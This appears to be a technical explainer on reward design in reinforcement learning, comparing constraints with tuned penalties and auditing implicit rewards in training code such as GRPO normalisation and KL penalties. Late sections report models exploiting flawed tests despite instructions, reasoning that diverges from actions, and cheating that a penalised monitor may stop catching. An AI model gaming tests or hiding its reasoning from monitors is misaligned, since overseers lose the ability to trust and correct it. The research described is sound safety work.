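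Developers could best test whether a reward is complete enough by optimising it harder than planned, using a larger model or longer training, and checking whether an independent measure of quality keeps rising with the reward. They could also track the covariance between the reward and each quantity they care about, comparing different actions in the same situation so that luck does not distort the result. If a harmful quantity starts to rise with reward, they need to add it to the reward, limit it or stop training.

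Passing such tests supports the reward only for agents about as capable as those tested, and only for the quantities the tests measured. Pan and colleagues' smaller networks would have passed in the traffic task because they had not learned to stop the car on the ramp.

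## Whether constraints work better than tuned penalties in practice

One argument for constraints is that the right penalty weight is hard to find. In experiments on simulated robots and language models, researchers have tested whether algorithms that adjust the weight automatically do better than tuned penalties.

### Three constrained algorithms

Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimization (CPO) in 2017. At each step, CPO picks the small policy update that it estimates will raise return most while keeping cost within the limit. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), an update can exceed the limit only by a small error term. Calculating the update usually involves inverting a large matrix, which *e-COP* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes as an obstacle to scaling.

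Reward constrained policy optimization, the 2018 method of Tessler and colleagues described earlier, instead allows violations during training and is designed to produce a final policy that meets the limit.

The multiplier in that method adds up past violations and often overshoots. In 2020 Adam Stooke and colleagues replaced this update rule with a feedback controller of the kind engineers use to hold a temperature steady:

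$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\xi+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here ξ is the current excess over the limit, I is the accumulated excess, and ∂ is any rise in cost since the last update. The older rule uses only the middle term. When the delivery robot starts 0.4 spills above its limit, K_I = 4 gives a multiplier of 1.6 after one round. Setting K_P = 10 immediately adds another 4 to the multiplier, which disappears as soon as spills return to the limit.

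### Results on simulated robots

In 2019 Alex Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots pursue goals while avoiding hazards. According to Moghimi and Ávila Pires's *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), simple Lagrangian methods matched or beat more sophisticated ones on these tasks. Lagrangian methods were also the safest overall in a later benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), although they struggled to earn reward with robot arms. Methods based on CPO kept returns high but became less safe as tasks grew more complex, despite CPO's theoretical guarantee.

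Rankings of safe reinforcement learning algorithms depend heavily on their implementation. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) compared implementations of the same algorithms in different software libraries. The ratio of average reward to average cost for constrained policy optimization (CPO) was 0.56 in one library, 0.27 in another and 0.17 in a third. Within the first library, the ratios for four different algorithms ranged only from 0.51 to 0.64.

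In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues compared automatically adjusted multipliers with the best fixed one. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four that involve navigating around hazards and four that involve moving forward quickly under a speed restriction. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds each. They plotted return against cost and used the curve to choose a fixed multiplier for each of two cost limits. They then trained agents at the same limits using the older gradient rule and a feedback controller to adjust the multiplier, for a total of 2,480 runs.

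These are some of the average returns and costs, with costs above the limit in bold:

| Task and cost limit | Fixed multiplier | Gradient rule | Feedback controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / **27.5** |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8 / **25.5** | 22.8 / **25.5** | 24.7 / **30.8** |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / **26.6** |
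| Half-cheetah, 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023 / **506** | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |

Among the methods that stayed within the limit, the gradient rule had the highest return in seven of the 16 combinations of task and limit, the controller in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining combination, the Goal task with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. The gradient rule broke the limit four times, by 11% at most. The controller and the fixed multiplier broke it seven times each, and on Goal with a limit of 10, the controller reached nearly three times that limit.

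Spoor and colleagues attribute the lack of an overall winner to the shape of the curve of return against cost. For Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, then steep again. A method that stops slightly short of the limit loses a lot of return where the curve is steep but little where it is flat, so the same degree of caution can make a method the best at one limit but not at another.

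The automatic rules come out ahead in the tally, but the fixed multiplier was at a disadvantage. Spoor and colleagues chose it from a smoothed curve, which sometimes gave the wrong value. In Circle, for example, the agent trained with it used less than a fifth of the cost allowance. They also rescaled the cost gradient throughout training so that reward and cost had equal influence at a multiplier of 1. This makes multipliers comparable between tasks, but a fixed multiplier then did not set a fixed exchange rate between return and cost, unlike an ordinary penalty. The controller was at a disadvantage too, because they tried only one setting, with the K_D term switched off.

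The automatic rules had a clearer advantage in consistency. On the four speed tasks at a limit of 400, the standard deviation of cost across seeds ranged from 199 to 428 with a fixed multiplier, 35 to 191 with the gradient rule and 25 to 132 with the controller. An automatic multiplier responds to the costs of its own run, so it can correct a run that starts to go wrong.

### How much work constraints save

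The search for a fixed multiplier required 25 candidate values for a single cost, and the number of combinations multiplies with each added cost. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) measured this on a task designed for video-game characters. The agent had to reach a goal while facing a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above zero 99% of the time. The researchers tried seven penalty weights for each requirement.

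| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

An alternative is to define each cost as 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. A limit on the average cost is then a limit on how often the behaviour occurs, such as "in lava at most 1% of the time". A designer can set this limit without trial runs to learn the scale of the cost.

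With any one of five requirements, the constrained agent learned the task. With all five at once, it met the requirements but never learned to reach the goal. The method for combining multipliers helps to explain this. An impossible requirement had made an ordinary multiplier grow until learning collapsed, so Roy and colleagues made all the weights sum to one:

$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0}+\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

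Each requirement has a score z that rises while the agent breaks it, and a₀ is a constant. The main reward gets whatever weight is left. If a₀ is 0 and all five scores are 3, each requirement gets nearly 20% of the weight and the main reward gets 1%.

The solution was to add a sixth requirement that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The main reward could then use that requirement's weight whenever it was larger than the main reward's own. If the sixth score is also 3, the main reward's weight rises to 17%. With this change, the agent met all the requirements and completed the task.

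The comparison with penalties is somewhat uneven, because agents in the penalty search trained for 3 million steps and those with five constraints trained for 10 million. Some of the 343 failed runs might have succeeded with longer training, but there would still have been as many combinations to try.

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, make task success a constraint from the outset. Robots trained only to complete a task often switch their motors rapidly between extremes, which wastes energy and causes wear. Designers usually add a penalty for effort and search for its weight. Bohez and colleagues instead minimise the penalty while requiring a minimum return:

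$$\min_\pi J_C(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_R(\pi)\ge \bar R$$

When the constraint is a minimum reward and the agent otherwise tries to reduce effort, the multiplier applies to the reward. It starts high, so the agent learns the task first. Once the agent reaches the minimum, the multiplier falls and the agent can reduce effort. In three simulated tasks with a maximum reward of 1 per step and a minimum of 0.9, agents trained this way had lower average penalties than agents trained on the usual reward or on task success alone.

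In one version, the multiplier varies with the robot's state, because otherwise a robot that must average a certain speed can alternate between moving too fast and too slowly. In another, the policy takes the minimum speed as an input, so one trained robot can walk efficiently at a range of speeds.

Whether to limit the cost or set a minimum for the reward depends on which of them has a natural threshold. People rarely know how much motor effort is acceptable for a robot, but they can say how often it should succeed.

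### Single episodes and later changes to the limit

Moghimi and Ávila Pires measured how often agents exceed a limit that they meet on average. In a driving task with a cost limit of 25, a standard Lagrangian agent averaged 19.2, but 29% of its episodes went over the limit, and those episodes averaged 48.1.

The paper's method penalises only the cost above the limit in each episode and gives the agent a running total of the cost. It reduced the share of episodes over the limit to 9.4% and the average cost to 11.0, while the return fell from 36.7 to 33.3. A version trained only for that limit exceeded it in 0.7% of episodes, with a return of 30.1.

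The more flexible version trains on many limits at once, so an operator can change the limit without retraining. In a harder driving task, separate limits for hazards, contact with vases and the speed of displaced vases gave a return of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. A single limit on the total cost gave a return of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2. Changing limits after training also helped the method's benchmark scores, because the researchers chose the best of four limits for each task after seeing the results.

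### A separate harm cost for language models

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied constrained training to language models. They asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately, rather than asking which answer they preferred overall. Annotators agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single preference.

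The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness data and a cost model C on the harm data, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones. The training problem is

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0$$

where d is a safety margin. Ideally, every answer would have a cost below zero, but Dai and colleagues replaced that requirement with one on the average because it was too hard to enforce. As with other limits on averages, very safe answers can therefore offset harmful ones.

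After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human annotators judged the answers, so the result does not depend on the cost model's scores. But the drop can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also added new preference data and, from the second round, prompts written to expose the model's weaknesses.

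The more direct test compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. High and low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still improved both goals less than the multiplier did, as judged by GPT-4. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also found that separate labels with a multiplier clearly beat training on a single preference. That comparison changed both the labels and the training method, so better labels may account for some of the gain.

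### Stopping each reward at a chosen level

Constraints can also keep a model from pursuing an imperfect reward too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue short conversations using two rewards. One measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. As training raised either reward, overall quality first rose and then fell. The researchers used these two turning points, which they call proxy points, as the constraint thresholds.

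| Objective | Result |
|---|---|
| Stay close to the original model while hitting both thresholds exactly | Best quality |
| Stay close to the original model while reaching at least both thresholds | Slightly lower, with one reward drifting past its threshold |
| Maximise both rewards while staying below the thresholds | Lower, with less stable training |

The last objective is the most literal way to cap a reward, but it keeps pushing rewards towards the limits that the constraints enforce. A reward can be held exactly at a threshold only if the multiplier can become negative, which pushes the reward back down when it is too high.

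The first two methods also beat fixed weights tuned with the same number of trial runs. The method that exactly hit the thresholds held up better when training ran three times as long. This makes sense because fixed weights suit a particular length of training, while a threshold also sets the point at which optimisation should stop.

Using constraints still requires finding the right thresholds. In experiments by Moskovitz and colleagues, moving both thresholds 10% up or down lowered final quality. The best pair also differed from the values found by studying each reward alone, because the rewards were correlated. The researchers found the thresholds by measuring quality directly, with an average of other automatic text scores. They also developed a way to search for thresholds within a single run, but it needs the same measurements. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported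 Regularization* (2025) applied the idea to a learned reward model and also needed a more trusted "gold" model to find the threshold.

Another weakness of adjusting multipliers during training is that the usual guarantees apply to an average over all the policies along the way, but developers want to deploy the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) develops an algorithm that guarantees convergence for the final policy when a language model must reach minimum scores on several objectives.

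### Fixed penalties that start at the limit

A moving multiplier may not be necessary. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a fixed weight but apply it only to the excess over the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so any policy that beats it must gain at least as much return as it loses in penalties. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, that policy can gain at most R, so its excess cost is at most R/λ. The paper states this bound for rewards between −R and R, but the gain can then be as large as 2R, so λ would have to be twice as large to guarantee the same bound.

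If the delivery robot is penalised only for spills above its limit of 0.1, any weight above 15 makes the half-Middle, half-Slow policy the best one. With an ordinary penalty, a weight above 15 would make the robot always take Slow. The threshold therefore provides much of the benefit that people credit to constraints, and the designer only has to choose a large enough weight.

However, the penalty switches on abruptly, and Agnihotri and colleagues note that this can make agents behave erratically near a limit. They add a quadratic term of strength β that takes effect when the cost is still λ/β below the limit. With λ = 2 and β = 10, it starts 0.2 below. They report matching or beating earlier methods on Safety Gym tasks.

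Human evaluators preferred Pandit and colleagues' language models in about 60% of comparisons with existing methods. The models also used a new cost model, so this result does not show how much the penalty contributed.

### When the cost is measured badly

Pandit and colleagues replaced Dai and colleagues' cost model because they found that it reacted to keywords. In one example, a user writing a novel asks how a character could pick a lock, and the assistant replies that this is impossible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Annotators labelled the reply safe, but the original cost model scored it 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also gave a score of 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

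They trace another fault to the training data. The original model learns partly from comparisons between answers, so even when two answers are both harmless, one has to be marked as more harmful. Five answers produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push a harmless answer into the unsafe range. Their replacement learns only from "safe" and "unsafe" labels, and agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time.

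A constraint cannot correct errors like these, and it can make their effects worse. The cost model from the last round of Safe RLHF classified about 86% of answers correctly. Suppose a detector makes mistakes on 14% of harmful answers and 14% of harmless ones. If h is the true share of harmful answers, the share it flags is

$$0.86h+0.14(1-h)=0.14+0.72h$$

A completely harmless model would still have 14% of its answers flagged. If the limit were 5%, the multiplier would keep rising, and the model could lower its flag rate only by avoiding whatever causes false alarms, such as naming the danger in a refusal. A fixed penalty creates the same incentive, but its weight does not grow.

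By contrast, the limit looks easy to meet if the detector misses harmful answers because they avoid the words it reacts to. The same thing happened when the delivery robot used the passage without a sensor. Developers would need a separate check, such as the human labels that Dai and colleagues collected, to find out whether the model is harmless.

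## Whether the training algorithm optimises the objective as written

The training code determines when an episode ends, how to average over the words of an answer and how to rescale rewards. Any of these steps can favour one behaviour over another, as an extra reward term would. People who compare penalties with constraints usually overlook this and assume that training maximises the formula the designer wrote.

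### Episode endings

Suppose a walking robot loses 1 unit of reward per step and earns 10 for reaching a goal 20 steps away. The episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or falls. Walking to the goal returns −10 and falling on the first step returns −1, so the best policy is to fall immediately. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for every step, walking to the goal returns 30, but wandering until the 100-step time limit returns 100.

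Over an episode of T steps, adding a constant c to every reward changes the return by

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

If episodes never end, adding a constant c to every reward raises the discounted return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the best policy stays the same. If the agent can influence how long episodes last, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes.

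Some robotics researchers add such a constant deliberately. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trains a legged robot to cross obstacles, gives a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and raises any negative total to zero. This removes the incentive to end an episode early, but a step worth −1 and a step worth −5 both count as zero, so the agent can't learn which is worse from that reward alone.

### Constraints as terminations

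Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, turned this effect into a way of enforcing limits, which they call constraints as terminations. Whenever the agent violates a constraint, it risks losing all later reward. With δ as the probability of that loss at each step, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\Big(\prod_{t'=0}^{t}(1-\delta_{t'})\Big)\,r_t\Big]$$

For each constraint, δ grows in proportion to the violation, up to a maximum that the designer sets. The method needs no multipliers and works with standard algorithms.

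A violation multiplies all reward from that step onwards by 1 − δ, so it lowers the agent's expected remaining return by δ times its value. With δ = 0.25, a robot whose expected remaining return is 40 loses 10 on average, and one whose expected remaining return is 4 loses 1. The method therefore penalises violations more when the expected remaining return is higher, and rewards them when it is negative.

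Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, found a related problem when designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. Designers usually subtract penalties for undesirable quantities such as power use. If r⁺ is the task reward, ψ the power used and w its weight, the agent receives

$$(1-\delta)(r^+-w\psi)=(1-\delta)\,r^+-w(1-\delta)\,\psi$$

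The factor 1 − δ shrinks the penalty as well as the task reward. Violent movements tend to use a lot of power and break limits on torque and speed, so the penalty shrinks when it is most needed. If a violation is certain to end all reward, δ is 1 and the penalty disappears.

The researchers solve this by using only non-negative reward terms. Instead of losing reward for using power, the robot earns a bonus of exp(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale. The bonus is largest when the robot uses no power. The following example sets w and μ to 1 and compares two movements that make equal progress on the task.

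| Movement | Task reward | Power, ψ | δ | Total with a penalty | Total with a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0.57 |
| Violent | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.38 |

The violent movement uses more power and breaks a limit, but with the penalty it still scores higher than the calm movement. The ranking reverses with the bonus.

The reversal happens only if the penalty outweighs the task reward. If the task reward were 2 instead of 0.2, the calm movement would score higher under the penalty too, by 1.0 to 0.6. The fix also brings back a survival bonus, because a robot that stands still collects the full reward for low power. The task reward therefore has to be large enough to make moving worthwhile. The paper's experiments compare different sets of constraints rather than penalties with bonuses, so only the algebra supports its rule.

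Even with this fix, the method doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within its limits. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues cap δ at 25% for most limits and expect the best policy to break them occasionally, whenever the gain exceeds the expected loss. The method also uses only the largest δ at each step, so breaking three limits at once is penalised no more than the worst of the three violations would be alone.

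A constraint's effect also depends on how the method scales violations. The original version divides each violation by the largest one seen for that constraint. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found that this can leave a constraint with almost no effect when they trained a simulated spacecraft to approach, grasp and steady a piece of tumbling debris. If one phase of such a task produces violations of 100 units and another requires precision to within 2 units, a violation of 2 gives a δ of only 0.25 × 2/100 = 0.005. The researchers solved this by splitting each affected constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a strict one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale.

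### Dividing by the length of an answer

Training code for language models contains similar effects. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), every token of answer i has the same advantage, A_i. The code averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over the G answers to a prompt. Leaving out the clipping that limits large updates, the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})$$

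where q is the prompt and |o_i| is the number of tokens in answer i. The policy gradient for the written objective has no division by |o_i|. With it, training proceeds as if each answer's advantage were A_i/|o_i|.

Suppose one of four answers is correct, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. A wrong answer of 100 tokens then receives −0.0058 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens receives only −0.00058. Training therefore favours longer wrong answers. It also favours shorter correct answers, because their positive advantage is divided among fewer tokens.

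Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this effect in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Answers grew longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, and researchers often took this as a sign of developing reasoning skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the division by length may be part of the cause. They also checked five open-source implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, and found that all five divide by length, although PPO's published objective doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division only changes the overall scale.

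Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length, and doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on mathematics problems with each version, answers grew longer under both as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after progress had slowed. On test problems, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. Some of the lengthening under GRPO therefore came from dividing by the answer's length, although the growth under Dr. GRPO must have had another cause.

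Later papers differ on the size of the effect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also reports the effect and finds that a model trained on correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as minor in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and incorrect answers roughly balance, but more serious in GSPO, a variant that works with the probability of a whole answer.

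Another option, used by the DAPO algorithm, is to divide by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives each token equal weight. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares such rules. In one small model trained with GRPO's averaging, wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones. This alone does not prove a bias, since hard problems can lead to both longer answers and more wrong ones.

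### Dividing by the spread of rewards

GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If a model answers a question correctly with probability ρ and each correct answer earns 1, the standard deviation is √(ρ(1 − ρ)). The update therefore follows the gradient of ρ divided by this quantity. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show which objective has that gradient:

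$$F(\rho)=2\arcsin\sqrt{\rho},\qquad F'(\rho)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}}$$

With many samples, and ignoring clipping and any KL penalty, GRPO in effect maximises the average of F(ρ) over questions, not the average success rate.

Both objectives increase with the success rate on any single question, but they can rank policies differently when doing better on one question means doing less well on another. Raising ρ from 45% to 55% adds 0.20 to F, while raising it from 1% to 11%, or from 89% to 99%, adds 0.48. Under GRPO, a gain of 10 points on a nearly solved question would therefore count for more than a gain of 15 points on one that the model gets right 45% of the time, which would add only 0.30.

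### Several rewards in one sum

The same division by the standard deviation has larger effects when the reward is a sum. Suppose an agent earns 10 for completing a task and 0.1 for correct formatting, so the designer values formatting at a hundredth of success. If one of four attempts succeeds, the standard deviation is about 4.33, and correct formatting raises an attempt's advantage by only about 0.02. If all four fail and one has correct formatting, the standard deviation is 0.043. The well-formatted failure then has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58, the same values as if it had been the only success.

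Reducing the formatting reward further would not help. If every attempt fails and the small reward is λs_i, then

$$A_i=\frac{\lambda s_i-\lambda\bar s}{\lambda\,\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) studied the consequences of the weight λ cancelling for language-model agents doing simulated household tasks. The agents earned a reward of 10 for success and a small extra reward for improving their predictions of the next observation. The extra reward resembled shaping terms that are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but the guarantee did not apply because the reward depended on the agent's own predictions.

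Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the prediction reward. In every case the agent eventually made nearly perfect predictions and completed at most 1% of its tasks. The largest advantages were similar at all three weights, between 7 and 9, because this implementation normalised rewards over all the steps in a group of attempts. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward. The division cancels the weight exactly only if the prediction reward accounts for nearly all the variation in the group, and in these runs a penalty for invalid actions also contributed some variation.

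Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, analyse the divisor in general. The variance of a sum of rewards is the sum of all their variances and covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_l R_l\Big)=\sum_l\sum_m \mathrm{Cov}(R_l,R_m)$$

In their example with three rewards, one reward varies on a much larger scale than the others and accounts for 91% of this total, so it largely determines how strongly the model learns from that group. The division scales all rewards within a group equally, so their relative weights stay the same within the group. However, it changes how much a given reward counts in one group compared with another.

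Hu and colleagues replace the covariances in the divisor with correlations, which do not depend on scale. They trained code-writing models with seven rewards, including one for passing all the tests and one for speed. Their largest coding model, with 7 billion parameters, solved an average of 51.5% of problems on four benchmarks, compared with 47.3% under GRPO. Three smaller models gained between 0.8 and 2.3 percentage points.

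*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different loss of information. GRPO gives two attempts with total rewards of 0 and 1 the same pair of advantages as two attempts with totals of 0 and 2, so an attempt that meets two goals gets no more credit than one that meets only one. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which doubles the advantage when the totals are 0 and 2. On a test of calling software tools, a small model's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 32.8%, and its share of correctly formatted answers rose from 76.3% to 80.7%.

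Normalising rewards separately changes their relative weights within a group. A reward that half of the attempts earn has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the method doubles its weight. If only 1% of attempts earn it, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and its weight is multiplied by about 10. The relative weight of formatting and accuracy can therefore shift as the model improves at either. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly criticises separate normalisation as another form of implicit reward weighting.

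Removing the division altogether does not always work. It fixed the problem for Wang's agents, but when Liu, Dong and colleagues tried it on tool calling, the model produced the required format 0% of the time. The accuracy reward in that experiment ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so the division may have helped the model learn the format by reducing the effect of the larger accuracy reward.

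Changing the written weights can also have less effect than a designer expects. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with one reward for correctness and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a competition test by less than half a percentage point. They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, the share of overlong answers rose steadily as the length weight was lowered, as intended.

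### The KL penalty as a reward on every token

A KL penalty charges the policy π for its divergence from a reference policy π_ref. For an answer y to a prompt x, this divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big]$$

Subtracting β times this from the expected reward R gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[R+\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big]$$

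The penalty is therefore equivalent to an extra reward on each token. With β = 0.02, if the policy gives a token a probability of 50% and the reference model gives it 1%, the extra reward is 0.02 × log(0.01/0.5), or −0.078. If the policy gives it 25% and the reference model 50%, the extra reward is 0.014. The extra reward applies to the chain of thought as well as the answer, even if no grader reads the chain of thought.

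The effect also depends on where the code puts the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines the simplest estimate, the log-ratio of the two probabilities for each sampled token. Subtracting this estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, but adding it to the training loss has no effect on average. The reference model's probability does not depend on the parameters being trained, so the gradient of the log-ratio is just ∇log π, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Moving the estimate from the reward to the loss would therefore disable the penalty, even though the logged divergence would still be correct.

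*A Comedy of Estimators* finds that GRPO's usual estimate of the KL divergence has the correct average value but the wrong gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another estimate, half the square of the log-ratio, which has the wrong average value but gives the correct gradient when placed in the loss, as long as the samples come from the current policy. An engineer therefore can't tell from an accurate divergence reading whether the penalty is working as intended.

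### What the KL penalty did to written reasoning

Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, found a side effect of this penalty in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (June 2026). They trained open-weight models on coding problems that the models could solve less than 2% of the time. The tests had flaws that let incorrect programs pass. The models learned to exploit these flaws despite instructions not to, whether or not training included a KL penalty.

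The penalty did make a model's written reasoning less likely to match what it then did. In Olmo-3-32b, mismatches were consistently more common with the penalty across three runs with different random seeds. In Qwen-2.5-32b, they were already common without the penalty and rose to nearly 100% with it. The coefficient β was 0.02, and the penalty contributed only about 2% to 3% of the total loss. Such a small term can still matter because the task reward may do little to counteract it on tokens that barely affect that reward.

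When the researchers applied the penalty only to the output tokens, not the reasoning tokens, the mismatch rate fell by roughly half. The remaining mismatches show that exempting the reasoning does not fully protect it. The same network produces both parts, so pressure on one can also change the other, but this experiment does not establish that as the cause.

Models whose reasoning matched their behaviour also did worse on separate tests of misalignment. Golechha and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off, in which models that reason openly about exploiting a flaw absorb more of the bad behaviour.

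The researchers call the work preliminary and are unsure how much it matters in practice. It involved three fixed flaws that could be exploited on every problem, and they do not have a clear explanation of the mechanism. They also do not know whether leading developers use KL penalties in their own training. They recommend that a company that says it does not optimise its models' chains of thought should also report any implicit rewards on them. Besides KL penalties, these could include length penalties and terms that encourage randomness in each token.

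### Auditing an implementation

An engineer can look for unstated rewards by starting at the parameter update and working backwards through the code, listing every term and operation through which a quantity could change the result. The list should include steps that choose the training data. The lunar robot's training code, for example, moved to harder terrain once the average tracking error fell below 0.15 metres, so that average affected what the robot trained on, unlike an ordinary log entry.

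The next step is to remove or neutralise each item in turn and train again.

| Part of the code | What to look for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Episode endings | Whether the agent can end an episode early or prolong it | Fix the episode length |
| Terminations for violations | Negative rewards that shrink during a violation | Set δ to zero in the reward only |
| Averaging over tokens | Division by the length of each answer | Divide by a constant |
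| Group normalisation | Small rewards that dominate when every attempt fails | Subtract the mean without dividing |
| KL penalty | Its place in the reward or the loss, and which tokens it covers | Set β to zero, then restrict the tokens |
| Data selection | Measurements that decide which tasks the agent sees | Choose tasks at random |

Wang's study is a good model because it kept the task and the prediction signal the same while changing how the signal entered training, in 74 variants planned in advance. Removing either the prediction reward or the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. Skipping groups in which every attempt failed helped only partly and left a shortfall of 9.9 percentage points.

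In some runs, Wang also trained the agents to predict observations through a separate term in the loss instead of through the reward, and success improved. But the agents did at least as well when Wang replaced the text they had to predict with shuffled or random text. With one seed, they averaged 78.8% success with the meaningless text, compared with 68.6% with the real text. The benefit came from the extra update itself, but deleting the term would have suggested that it came from learning to predict observations.

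These tests need several random seeds. In Wang's largest model, the same recipe collapsed with two seeds and gave its best result for a real prediction signal with the third. Removing one item at a time can also miss interactions. For example, if two terms both discourage long answers, removing either may change little, so the engineer would have to remove both to see their effect.

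## Whether penalising a detected behaviour removes it

When developers penalise a behaviour that a monitor flags, the number of flags usually falls. The behaviour may have become rarer, or the monitor may be missing more of it. Suppose a language model cheats on half its tasks and a monitor catches 90% of the cheating, so the monitor flags 45% of answers. After training with a penalty, the monitor flags 5%. If it still catches 90% of the cheating, the model now cheats on about 5.6% of tasks. If it now catches only 10%, the model cheats as often as before. To tell these cases apart, researchers have built tasks in which they can count the cheating without the monitor.

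### Logging, penalising and screening

Developers can log a monitor's output, subtract a penalty from the reward when the monitor fires, or screen answers by dropping flagged ones from the update. Under GRPO, these three uses give answers different advantages. Let r_i be the reward of answer i, w the penalty, and m_i a flag that is 1 if the monitor fires on that answer and 0 otherwise.

- Logging leaves every advantage unchanged, because m_i does not enter the calculation.
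- A penalty replaces every r_i with r_i − w·m_i before the code calculates the mean and standard deviation.
- Screening calculates the mean and standard deviation from unflagged answers only, and sets the advantage of flagged answers to zero.

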